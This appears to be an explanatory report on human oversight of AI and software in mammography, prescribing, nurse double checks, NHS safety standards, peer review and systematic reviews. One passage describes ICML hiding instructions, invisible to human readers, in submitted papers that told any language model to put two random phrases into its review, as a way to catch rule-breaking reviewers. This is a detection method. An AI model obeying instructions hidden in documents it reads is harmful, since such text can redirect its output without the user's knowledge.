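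Second readers found cancer in 20 readings where the first reader had missed it, but in 13 others their suspicion led them to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. They never dismissed a cancer that a colleague had marked. In another 32 readings, both readers missed the cancer.

Telling second readers who had read first seemed to help. They corrected the first reader in 19.1 per cent of cases when they knew, compared with 13.6 per cent when they did not. This is more direct evidence on labelling than the studies of general warnings provide, but the figures combine AI and human first readers, so they don't isolate the effect of an AI label. The paper's counts of corrected errors also imply a lower overall rate than these figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

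The setting was artificial in other ways. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, in an ordinary screening population, their second readers would have recalled 208 women per 1,000 when the AI read first and 168 when a radiologist did. In ScreenTrustCAD, reading by two radiologists led to about 29 recalls per 1,000. Readers who know a study includes many cancers may be far more suspicious than on a normal working day.

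### Errors that AI and readers share

A human certifier can correct an AI's error only if they recognise it. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. Three specialists had each labelled every photograph for three diseases without seeing the AI's verdict or each other's labels. The researchers used these labels to reconstruct a procedure in which the AI and one specialist read each photograph and a second specialist settled any disagreement.

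The procedure needed between 1.02 and 1.11 human readings per photograph, about half as many as having two specialists read each one and a third settle disagreements. It corrected most of the AI's false alarms but a much smaller share of its misses. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes, it removed 90 to 97 per cent of the false alarms, depending on which specialists took part, and caught 46 to 54 per cent of the misses. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, it removed 64 to 94 per cent of the false alarms and caught 3 to 30 per cent of the misses.

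As in Berger and colleagues' simulations, nobody reviewed a case when the AI and the first reader made the same mistake. Their errors were strongly correlated for macular degeneration. At least two of the three specialists recognised 84.5 per cent of all cases of the disease, but they rarely did so when the AI had missed the case. Such cases are often borderline, and the specialists disagreed about the threshold for disease. One labelled 17.4 per cent of the photographs as positive and another only 7.8 per cent.

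The results therefore depended on the choice of specialist. The two combinations that included the specialist most ready to label an eye as diseased found 91.6 and 95.0 per cent of macular degeneration cases. The combination without that specialist found 84.2 per cent but raised fewer false alarms. A programme could choose its human readers partly for how well they notice what its AI tends to miss.

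Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI. On the other hand, the specialists' own labels helped determine the right answers, which may have favoured the human pairs. The arbitrators gave their verdicts without seeing the AI's, so the study does not test for automation bias.

### When the tool is more accurate than its certifier

A human certifier is harder to justify when the tool is usually right and the person is often wrong. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 cases and a physician working alone correctly diagnoses 50. If the physician is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong, the physician will correctly diagnose 10 of the 20 cases the AI got wrong and misdiagnose 40 of the 80 it got right.

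If the physician who certified the AI's work overruled it at every disagreement, accuracy would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. In every 100 cases, the physician would correct ten of the AI's errors but reverse 40 of its correct readings. Selective overruling improves accuracy only if it corrects more of those ten errors than it introduces among the 40 correct readings. If the physician and the AI find the same cases hard, there are fewer than ten errors to correct.

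The certifier may do better to check the AI's evidence than to make a separate diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that checking is easier for some tasks than others. A radiologist can quickly inspect the spot that an AI has marked on a mammogram, but checking a complex diagnosis may take much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but that alone does not make physicians better at knowing when to accept a model's answer.

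Human readers can still add information that the tool lacks. Of the 1,110 women recalled in MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 169 because of reported symptoms rather than anything in the images. People also removed most of the AI's false alarms in ScreenTrustCAD. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, but only after readers in consensus meetings had cleared 2,301 of the 3,162 women it flagged.

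Somebody must also watch for failures of the system as a whole. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, and radiologists read them as usual. In ScreenTrustCAD, the researchers had set the AI's threshold to raise cancer detection by 2 per cent, but the actual increase was larger. Dembrower and colleagues concluded that hospitals may need to recalibrate such systems repeatedly. A person can do this kind of tool validation well without being better than the AI at reading mammograms.

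If a hospital used AI as the only first reader, no radiologist would look at the images of about 94 per cent of women. Dembrower and colleagues note that this raises questions about medical responsibility and public acceptance. Because nobody would have examined those women's images, the hospital would have to make whoever validated the system and chose its threshold responsible for their normal results.

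## Second checks of prescriptions and medicines in hospitals

Several people check a hospital medicine, but each checks something different, whereas the two readers in breast screening look for the same disease in the same images. Suppose a doctor uses the hospital's electronic prescribing software to order 60 milligrams of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The software's decision support shows an alert when it detects a problem, such as two drugs that interact. A pharmacist then verifies the order, one nurse draws up the dose and a second nurse checks it.

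| Step | Who uses the software | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | The doctor, who enters the order and accepts or overrides any alert | The doctor, who signs the order |
| Verification | The pharmacist, who reads the order alongside the patient's record | The pharmacist, who releases the drug |
| Preparation | The first nurse, who reads the order on the electronic chart | The second nurse, who checks the syringe |
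| Giving the dose | The first nurse, who records it | Both nurses, if the hospital requires a bedside check |

The doctor operates the decision support, and the pharmacist is the first person who can act as a separate certifier. The second nurse certifies only that the syringe matches the order. If the child's kidneys are failing and 60 milligrams is too much, the second nurse can correctly confirm that the syringe holds 60 milligrams, and the child will still get an overdose.

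### When alerts mislead the prescriber

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how alerts affect the first step, prescribing. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine hypothetical patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave a correct alert. For another three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew it wouldn't. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference built into the software.

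| | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students with wrong alerts made far more omission and commission errors than students with no alerts, even though they could find the correct answer with one click. Interrupting the students or giving them more complicated cases made no significant difference.

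By the same figures, decision support that is usually right would reduce errors. If the software flagged 90 of 100 dangerous orders, doctors who behaved like these students would let through about seven of those 90 and about eight of the ten that the software missed. That makes 15 errors, compared with 49 without the software. But about eight of the 15 would have no alert attached, so a pharmacist who reviewed only overridden alerts would not find them.

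Qualified doctors may do better than students. The wrong alerts may also have done extra harm by drawing attention to the safe medicine, which would not happen if the software gave no alert.

### What the pharmacist can add

A pharmacist who verifies an order considers the dose, how often the patient will receive it, and the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* reports that inspectors expect US hospitals to have a pharmacist review nearly every order in advance. Exceptions include emergencies in which waiting could harm the patient.

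In the gentamicin example, a pharmacist who looks up the child's latest kidney test can find the problem without any alert. A second checker helps most when they notice different things from the first, and pharmacists are likely to do so because they know more about drugs than most doctors. They lose some of this advantage if they rely on alerts from the same software. Lyell and colleagues' experiment did not include a pharmacist, so it can't show how many of the students' errors a pharmacist would have caught.

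Records of the errors that pharmacists correct leave out the errors they miss. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists*, which covers community pharmacies, reports that the most common electronic prescribing errors needing a pharmacist's intervention came from inaccurate instructions on how to use the medicine. A pharmacist can often see such an error on the prescription itself, but a dose that is wrong only because of the patient's kidney test results is easier to overlook. To estimate how many errors pharmacists miss, a hospital could have a second pharmacist review a random sample of approved orders without seeing the alerts.

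A hospital could also have AI sort orders by risk, much as AI sorts mammograms in Sweden, so that the pharmacist spends longer on the dangerous ones. But a low score could reassure the pharmacist, as missing alerts seem to have reassured the students in Lyell and colleagues' study. The AI and the prescribing software might also share a fault, such as an out-of-date weight for the child. A trial of this should therefore count the dangerous orders that received low scores as well as measure the time saved.

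### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a child is prescribed 60 milligrams of gentamicin and the vial holds 80 milligrams in 2 millilitres, so the correct volume is 1.5 millilitres. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the volume from the order and the vial before looking at the syringe the first nurse has prepared. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the other nurse the volume and asks her or him to confirm it. Independent and primed checks correspond roughly to blinded and open checks.

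Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, proposed a framework for defining and classifying double checks, because hospitals and researchers use the term for quite different things. The safety consultancy Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* gives "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" as an example of priming. The question makes the second nurse more likely to see what they expect. If the first nurse had drawn up the whole 80-milligram vial and said "60 milligrams of gentamicin", a colleague might read the drug's name on the label, agree, and miss the extra 20 milligrams.

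Staff may not see priming as a fault. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a double check, while three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Two nurses can therefore check a medicine together and wrongly believe they have followed a policy that requires independent checks.

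### What studies of nurse checks have found

In their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) concluded that there is insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks (conclusion reproduced on the website IVTeam). Most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. Only three of the studies were of good quality, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One of the three found a significant association between double checks and fewer errors, one found none, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

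*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites Koyama and colleagues as having shown that double-checking by nurses is not effective. This overstates their finding of insufficient evidence, which is weaker than evidence of no effect.

An older comparison suggests that double checks may have a real but small benefit. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 medicines. If each check takes the second nurse two minutes, preventing one error takes about 39 hours of nursing time. That could be worthwhile for a chemotherapy drug but not for a mild painkiller.

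The largest set of direct observations comes from an Australian children's hospital, where Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses care for more than 1,500 patients, according to PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the observed doses. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses did a primed check for 92.5 per cent of these, an incomplete check or none for 6.5 per cent, and an independent check for 1 per cent, or about 36 doses.

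Human Reliability reports that Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double checks and errors when the checks were mandatory. Because so few checks were independent, this result comes mainly from comparing primed checks with incomplete or missing ones. It is evidence against the nurses' usual practice, but provides little evidence about the independent check that the policy required.

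Optional double checks were associated with a small but significant reduction in errors. One explanation is that nurses who choose to ask for a check want an answer, so both people pay attention. But nurses were also more likely to do optional checks when they were not multitasking, and they may make fewer errors then anyway.

In simulations, hospital staff have left double checks incomplete and missed errors in steps they did check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double check could have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where nurses had checked the step that was wrong and not noticed the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulation with eight planted errors and hazards. They dealt correctly with a median of six, but completed a median of only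 one of the seven items in the double check. Only 55 per cent noticed a documented allergy, and 60 per cent noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record.

Some results are more favourable. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double checks with a 30 per cent lower risk of omitted doses, although the prescriptions that staff double-checked may have differed in kind from the rest. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with those that double-checked every drug. The 24 units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than those that double-checked every drug, but with so few units the survey could have missed a real difference.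 Units that look harder for errors may also report more of them.

The 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues found no demonstrated advantage for two-person checks in other hazardous industries, so those industries don't offer hospitals a better model. Most of the studies in the review were only of fair quality.

### Why a required check can add little

The simplest reason is that nurses skip some checks, especially difficult ones. Zhao and colleagues describe a study in a British children's hospital where nurses double-checked most steps more than 90 per cent of the time but double-checked only 30 per cent of dose calculations. In the gentamicin example, the first nurse is most likely to make a mistake in the calculation. Nurses in other studies said they were more likely to skip a check if they knew the drug well or trusted their colleague. Skipping a check is a sensible way to save time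 when the nurse judges the risk correctly, but even a familiar drug can be put in the wrong syringe.

Even when both nurses take part, the second may check little. Human Reliability's author, who used to observe hospital wards, recalls nurses joking about the "goldfish check", in which one nurse held up a bag of clear fluid some distance away and the other could confirm little more than that it contained no goldfish. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question how a senior colleague has prepared a drug.

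A check can also come too early to catch an error. In the simulated resuscitations, departures from correct procedure while giving the drug made up only 3 per cent of all departures, but a third of those that contributed most to clinically significant errors. Many involved the speed of an infusion, since a nurse can set the pump to the wrong rate after two nurses have agreed on the contents of the syringe.

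Finally, checks take time from other work. Human Reliability describes a night shift on which two nurses had to care for 12 patients because a colleague was off and temporary staff had not arrived. Two of the patients needed constant individual attention, yet the rules required a second nurse to check every intravenous infusion. To follow the rule, a nurse would have had to leave a patient who was not supposed to be alone.

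Waiting for a check can harm a patient. On another ward, a woman went without nutrition for more than a day because staff could not use her feeding tube until an X-ray had confirmed its position. The hospital had a good reason for the rule, since a misplaced tube at another hospital had sent feed into a patient's lungs. But whoever wrote the rule also needed to make sure a radiographer would be available.

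These problems favour fewer but more independent checks. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving them for higher-risk situations and giving nurses enough staff and space to do them. Education, reminders and feedback have improved compliance in some studies, but more signatures do not necessarily prevent more errors. ECRI also supports selective use. It says practitioners are better at finding other people's errors than their own, but that rechecking their own work hours or days later can help when no second person is available. A pharmacist preparing chemotherapy for the next day might be able to wait that long, but a nurse in an emergency could not.

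Software can take over some of the comparisons. Dutch nurses told researchers that a barcode system completed five of the seven steps in their double check by comparing the scanned patient and drug with the electronic record. Scanning a barcode can confirm that the vial contains gentamicin, but not how much the nurse has drawn up. The second nurse could use the time saved to calculate the volume independently.

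### Two safety officers in England

England also separates duties before a hospital starts using prescribing software. Two National Health Service (NHS) standards cover the clinical risks of health IT systems, one for the system's maker (DCB0129) and one for the organisation using it (DCB0160). The maker and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who signs off the system as safe. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, confirms that the standards cover drug interaction checkers in electronic prescribing systems.

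The maker's officer would check, for instance, whether the software calculates a correct dose limit for a 12-kilogram child. The maker can't know whether ward staff record the child's weight where the software can read it, so the hospital's officer would check that. The maker must give the hospital its safety report, including any precautions it expects the hospital to take, such as making the weight field compulsory.

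This division works only if the two officers check different things. 8fold Governance, a company that provides safety officers, complains that some hospital officers try to re-audit the maker's whole technical file, and says the distinction between the roles becomes meaningless if both do the same assessment. A hospital officer still needs to read the maker's report sceptically, but adds more by watching how the wards use the software.

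Both officers do tool validation. Neither sees the child's prescription, so their approval can't replace the pharmacist's.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions of the standards date from 2018, and health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and in February 2026 it allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers too. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions, but the older duty still applies to the current ones.

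Many NHS organisations have no record of having followed the standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025. Of the technologies for which they received safety data, 17.3 per cent had full assurance under both standards and 70.1 per cent had no documented assurance. Without that documentation, a hospital can't show that anyone assessed the risk, though the system may still be safe.

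Lack of time is part of the explanation. In a follow-up described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, reported an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers each. The earlier survey found an average of 107 technologies per trust, so each full-time post covers roughly 80. Officers probably have even less time than this suggests, because they typically have other duties too.

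Between June and September 2026, NHS England consulted on revising both standards. Its focus groups had said that the standards do not cover AI adequately. NHS England asked whether to extend the guidance to AI, whether to keep the safety officer role, and whether officers need protected time. The follow-up study proposes combining central assessment of products with local risk management. Trusts could then avoid each assessing the same product from scratch, and their safety officers could have more time to study how staff use it.

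## Peer review and evidence synthesis

Authors usually write a scientific paper and vouch for it, reviewers look for faults, and an editor decides whether to publish it. Authors and reviewers now both use AI. The large AI conferences, which publish papers much as journals do, have written detailed rules for its use and started to punish people who break them.

### Author, reviewer and area chair

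At a conference, an area chair does much of the editor's work, supervising the reviewers of a group of papers and recommending which to accept. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, expects area chairs to judge the quality of each review and know each paper well enough to argue about its technical content. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must give a justification as thorough as a full review.

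Suppose an author asks a language model to summarise earlier research for a paper's introduction. The author is the operator and, under NeurIPS's rules, also answers for the whole paper, including its references. The reviewers and the area chair can keep the paper out of the conference, but accepting it doesn't make them answerable for its mistakes. The quality reviewer in an audit can similarly block a report, but the engagement partner remains responsible for it.

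A reviewer who asks a language model to find a paper's weaknesses becomes the model's operator, and the area chair has to judge the output. The area chair sees the finished review but usually not the prompt, and can't easily tell whether the reviewer read the paper. If three reviewers used the same model, the area chair might mistake one model's output for agreement among three experts.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language technology, tries to keep reviewers' opinions separate. When authors resubmit a paper and one of the original reviewers is unavailable, the substitute must write a draft review before seeing the earlier ones. Reviewers' opinions would be less separate if they used the same AI model.

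### What reviewers may use AI for

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on the use of language models in peer review. Policy A banned their use. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers, and reviewers said which policy they preferred.

Under Policy B, a reviewer may ask a model to explain the mathematics. In ICML's suggested workflow, the reviewer then writes down the paper's strengths and weaknesses and an overall judgement without the model, and only then uses the model to tidy the wording. This is the "own judgement first" arrangement, except that the model has already helped the reviewer understand the paper.

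Other venues set different limits on AI use in peer review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lets reviewers use AI only for help with wording. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) sets out its rules in *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*. The journal publisher Elsevier tells reviewers not to use generative AI in the scientific review of a paper, according to Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*.

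| Venue | What reviewers may do with a language model | How the venue backs up the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Nothing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines | May reject the reviewer's own papers |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Get help understanding the paper and related work, and polish the review | May reject the reviewer's own papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Use the conference's own model, on permitted papers only | Area chairs judge each review |
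| AAAI | Improve the wording but not generate content | Holds reviewers responsible for the whole review |
| ACL Rolling Review | Not submit a review that a model generated | May bar the reviewer's papers from the next cycle |
| ICLR 2027 | Get limited help with writing, if they disclose it | Requires the reviewer's own assessment and a record of the exchange |
| Elsevier | Nothing in the scientific review | Reviewers accept the rule when they agree to review |

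Some of these restrictions are mainly about confidentiality rather than the quality of AI reviews. Authors submit papers in confidence, and AAAI and NeurIPS both worry that a reviewer who pastes one into a commercial chatbot may leak it.

ICLR's rule helps area chairs judge the quality of a review because they can compare the final text with the reviewer's unaided assessment and with the prompts. ICLR treats a large mismatch as misrepresentation. Only holding reviewers responsible for their text does not help chairs judge quality. Under ICLR's rule, a reviewer could still read the model's answer first and then write an "unaided" assessment that agrees with it, which would be hard to detect.

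### Catching reviewers who broke the rules

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML hid instructions in papers to check whether reviewers were following Policy A. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both in its review. The chance of picking a given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by coincidence. A person also inspected every flagged review. The organisers did not use general AI-text detectors, which can mistake a review that a person wrote and AI polished for one that AI wrote entirely.

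The trap caught 506 reviewers, who had used language models in 795 reviews. All 506 had agreed to follow Policy A, which banned language models, and ICML had not assigned it to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. The 795 made up about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference, but the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher, since only reviewers under that policy could break the rule. Many others probably escaped detection, because the trap mostly caught people who gave a model the whole file and pasted in its answer, and because the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period.

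ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers. It requires each paper's authors to nominate a qualified reviewer, and 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers were nominated this way. When a nominated reviewer broke Policy A, ICML rejected the paper, which also penalised the reviewer's co-authors. The organisers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. Their results are good evidence that a promise not to use AI is unreliable, but they do not show whether the AI-written reviews missed more faults than human ones would have.

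Conferences have also acted against authors. ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. NeurIPS found that 273 of 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track had the highest possible score on an AI-text detector. The detector gives that score when it finds signs of AI throughout a paper. AI may not have written every word, and the score can't be used to tell whether the authors checked the text.

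### Invented references in accepted papers

An invented reference is one of the easiest errors to check, because anyone can search for the title. Yet Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025, which accepted more than 100 of them for its main proceedings or companion volume. Authors, reviewers and area chairs all let the references through.

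The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) reports that reviewers spotted many non-existent references in papers submitted for its 2026 conference, and that those papers were rejected. The final checks before publication found the same fault in over 100 more papers, all of which had already been accepted. Software flagged the suspicious references, senior organisers confirmed that the works did not exist, and ACL then rejected the papers.

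The earlier misses probably happened because nobody was specifically assigned to look up references. A reviewer with little time will concentrate on the methods and results, and may assume that the authors or another reviewer has checked the rest. ACL's final check succeeded because it used software that could check the references in every paper and left only the doubtful cases to people.

The same check would miss a real paper that an author has misdescribed. ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers that such errors are becoming more common as authors rely on AI summaries instead of reading the papers they cite. To catch them, someone has to compare the author's description with the cited paper, which takes much longer than confirming that the paper exists.

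### An AI review for every paper

For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used an OpenAI model. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate stages, drafted a review, then criticised and revised the draft. The organisers produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. Each was labelled as AI-generated, and none gave a score or a recommendation.

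This arrangement separates the operator from the decision-maker more clearly than a reviewer's private use of a chatbot does, because the organisers wrote the prompts and other people decided which papers to accept. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that humans are solely responsible for decisions and that senior committee members must exclude harmful content. Authors could reply to the AI review, but the system did not revise it in response, so human reviewers had to weigh the reply.

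Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey. On average, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But respondents considered the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

Among reviewers and chairs, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper. This may be because the AI's points were mostly unimportant or because people had already made up their minds. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether these reviews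 improved decisions.

Biswas and colleagues separately tested the system on 783 errors planted in published papers. It found 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a single prompt. Of the errors about a paper's significance, the stage that assesses significance found 53 per cent, but the final review mentioned only 45 per cent. An area chair who reads only the final review will not see the errors it omitted.

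NeurIPS designed a better test of how AI affects human reviewers. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI, open-ended use of a model, or use with more guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The results do not seem to be public yet.

Before the 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors comments from a Google AI tool on about 4,500 papers and did not show the comments to reviewers or chairs. Authors could correct mistakes early, and the reviewers' judgements stayed independent of the tool.

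### How many planted errors reviewers find

Two benchmarks from November 2026 measured how well AI systems find errors that researchers had planted in real papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used papers in astrophysics and machine learning.

| | Litvak | Zubeldia and colleagues |
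|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 30 |
| Planted errors | 100 | 357 |
| Best system | Found 71% | Found 70.6% in astrophysics, 81.1% in machine learning |
| All systems together | Found 93% | Not a headline result |
| False alarms | Not measured | Under 10% of checked comments for most systems |

In Litvak's benchmark of 100 errors, the worst of the 11 systems found 30 and the best found 71. The systems missed partly different errors, so together they found 93, whereas running the same model three times found no additional errors. This matches the code-review experiment, in which adding a model from a second company helped more than running the first model again. But the systems also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in 5,000 would have been missed by all 11, but all 11 missed seven of the 100.

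All seven were omissions, meaning Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but no system did.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the score of 93 does not reflect how much work it would take to use the results. The 11 systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, or about 360 per paper, including duplicates and comments on faults the papers already had. At one minute per comment, an area chair would need six hours to go through the comments on one paper. Litvak also used an AI judge to decide which errors each system had found, and did not check all 100 by hand.

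Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms using copies of the papers without planted errors, and most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent. That rate covers only definite claims of error, not vaguer criticisms, and it hides large differences between subjects. Comments on mathematics were wrong 30 per cent of the time in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. An area chair could therefore accept most comments about inconsistencies fairly readily but should have someone check an alleged mathematical error.

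The operator's instructions greatly affected how many errors the AI found. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, an AI agent called Claude Code found 29 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 34 per cent in machine learning. With detailed instructions, the same model with the same tools found 61 and 73 per cent. Two reviewers could therefore name the same tool on a disclosure form but submit reviews of very different quality, so conferences have good reason to collect the prompts.

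Requiring a check worked better than merely allowing it, at least in astrophysics. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, had to retrieve them, and it found 47 per cent of the citation errors in that field, while no other system exceeded 27 per cent. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

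Neither benchmark gave the papers to human reviewers. In a trial at the medical journal BMJ, Schroter and colleagues (2008) found that reviewers spotted, on average, fewer than three of nine major errors planted in a paper. Three reviewers who each independently found 30 per cent of the errors would together find about 66 per cent, which is close to the best AI systems' scores. The comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different, and because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others.

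Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), people read 50 of the contradictions that a model had inserted into conference papers and judged that 34 per cent did not fit the surrounding sentences. Both November benchmarks also leave out a paper's originality and importance. Respondents to AAAI's survey most often criticised the AI reviews for judging these poorly.

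### Two screeners in a systematic review

Systematic reviews combine the evidence from every study on a question. Researchers search databases, compare each title and abstract with fixed criteria, and read the remaining papers in full. Two people often screen the abstracts independently, then settle their disagreements, much as two radiologists do with mammograms.

A screener who wrongly includes a study does little harm, because somebody will read it in full and reject it. Wrongly excluding a study is an omission error, and later stages rarely correct it because nobody opens the paper again. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, estimated that two screeners together missed only about 3 per cent. If each missed 13 per cent independently, both would miss the same study 1.7 per cent of the time, so their misses were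 only weakly correlated. This is some of the clearest evidence for a second, blinded checker.

Whether AI can replace one of two human screeners depends on how often it keeps relevant studies that the other screener misses. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means two screeners agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

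In one of the six reviews, a researcher selected 31 of 162 papers and the models selected a combined 21, so the models missed at least ten of the researcher's choices. If a team kept every paper that either the person or the AI selected, those misses would not exclude any papers, but the team would lose whatever a second person would have added. If the AI screened alone and people read only what it kept, the AI would exclude about a third of the relevant papers before anyone saw them.

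The models often excluded a paper because its abstract lacked the expected words. In a review of women's participation in open-source software, they rejected papers that were about people leaving projects but never used the terms "contribution" or "participation". The human screeners understood the connection and, when an abstract was vague, tended to keep the paper to be safe. Mäntylä and colleagues attributed only five disagreements to human error, and only one of those involved a model keeping a paper that the person had excluded. But in most of the reviews, at least two people had already agreed on the answer, which left few human errors for a model to find.

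The rule for combining several models' decisions also matters. In a review of AI testing in industry, a researcher selected 33 of 445 papers, and three models selected 43 when all had to agree. Accepting any paper that either of two models chose would have given 228, mostly because one model marked papers as relevant for almost any mention of industry. Mäntylä and colleagues chose the stricter rule partly because of this result, so the good agreement in that review may not carry over to a new one.

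Guidance so far deals more with responsibility than with method. In a 2025 joint statement, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine, and three similar organisations said that authors remain responsible for their reviews, including the decision to use AI. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend testing whether a model understands the review's key terms, running more than one model, and having people concentrate on borderline cases. They have not yet tested whether these steps reduce the number of missed studies.

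When reviewers concentrate on borderline cases, nobody looks at a relevant paper that every model confidently rejects. A person can screen a random sample of the rejected papers, but the sample has to be large. If the models rejected 3,000 papers and 28 of them were relevant, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no relevant papers.

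## Reported failures where AI output passed review

AI errors have sometimes passed every internal check and reached a client, a court or the public. Four cases are unusually well documented. In 2025, Deloitte sold the Australian government a report with invented sources, and lawyers from two firms submitted a brief with invented citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*. In 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell made a similar mistake in a bankruptcy court. That year, a US judge also ruled in a case about officials who had used ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to cancel.

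| Case | Who ran the tool | Who signed | Did the signatory know about the AI? | Check on paper | Who found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Members of the project team | The firm | Unclear | Review of AI output against its sources | A welfare academic |
| *Lacey* | A partner at one law firm | The same partner | Yes, but the other firm did not | Citation check before filing | The official who received the brief |
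| Sullivan & Cromwell | Somebody at the firm | The firm | Unclear | AI policy and a second review of citations | The opposing law firm |
| Humanities grants | Government cost-cutting staff | The agency's acting chair, in name | Unclear, but he knew that many of the reasons were wrong | The agency's own grant review | The acting chair, then the grant holders |

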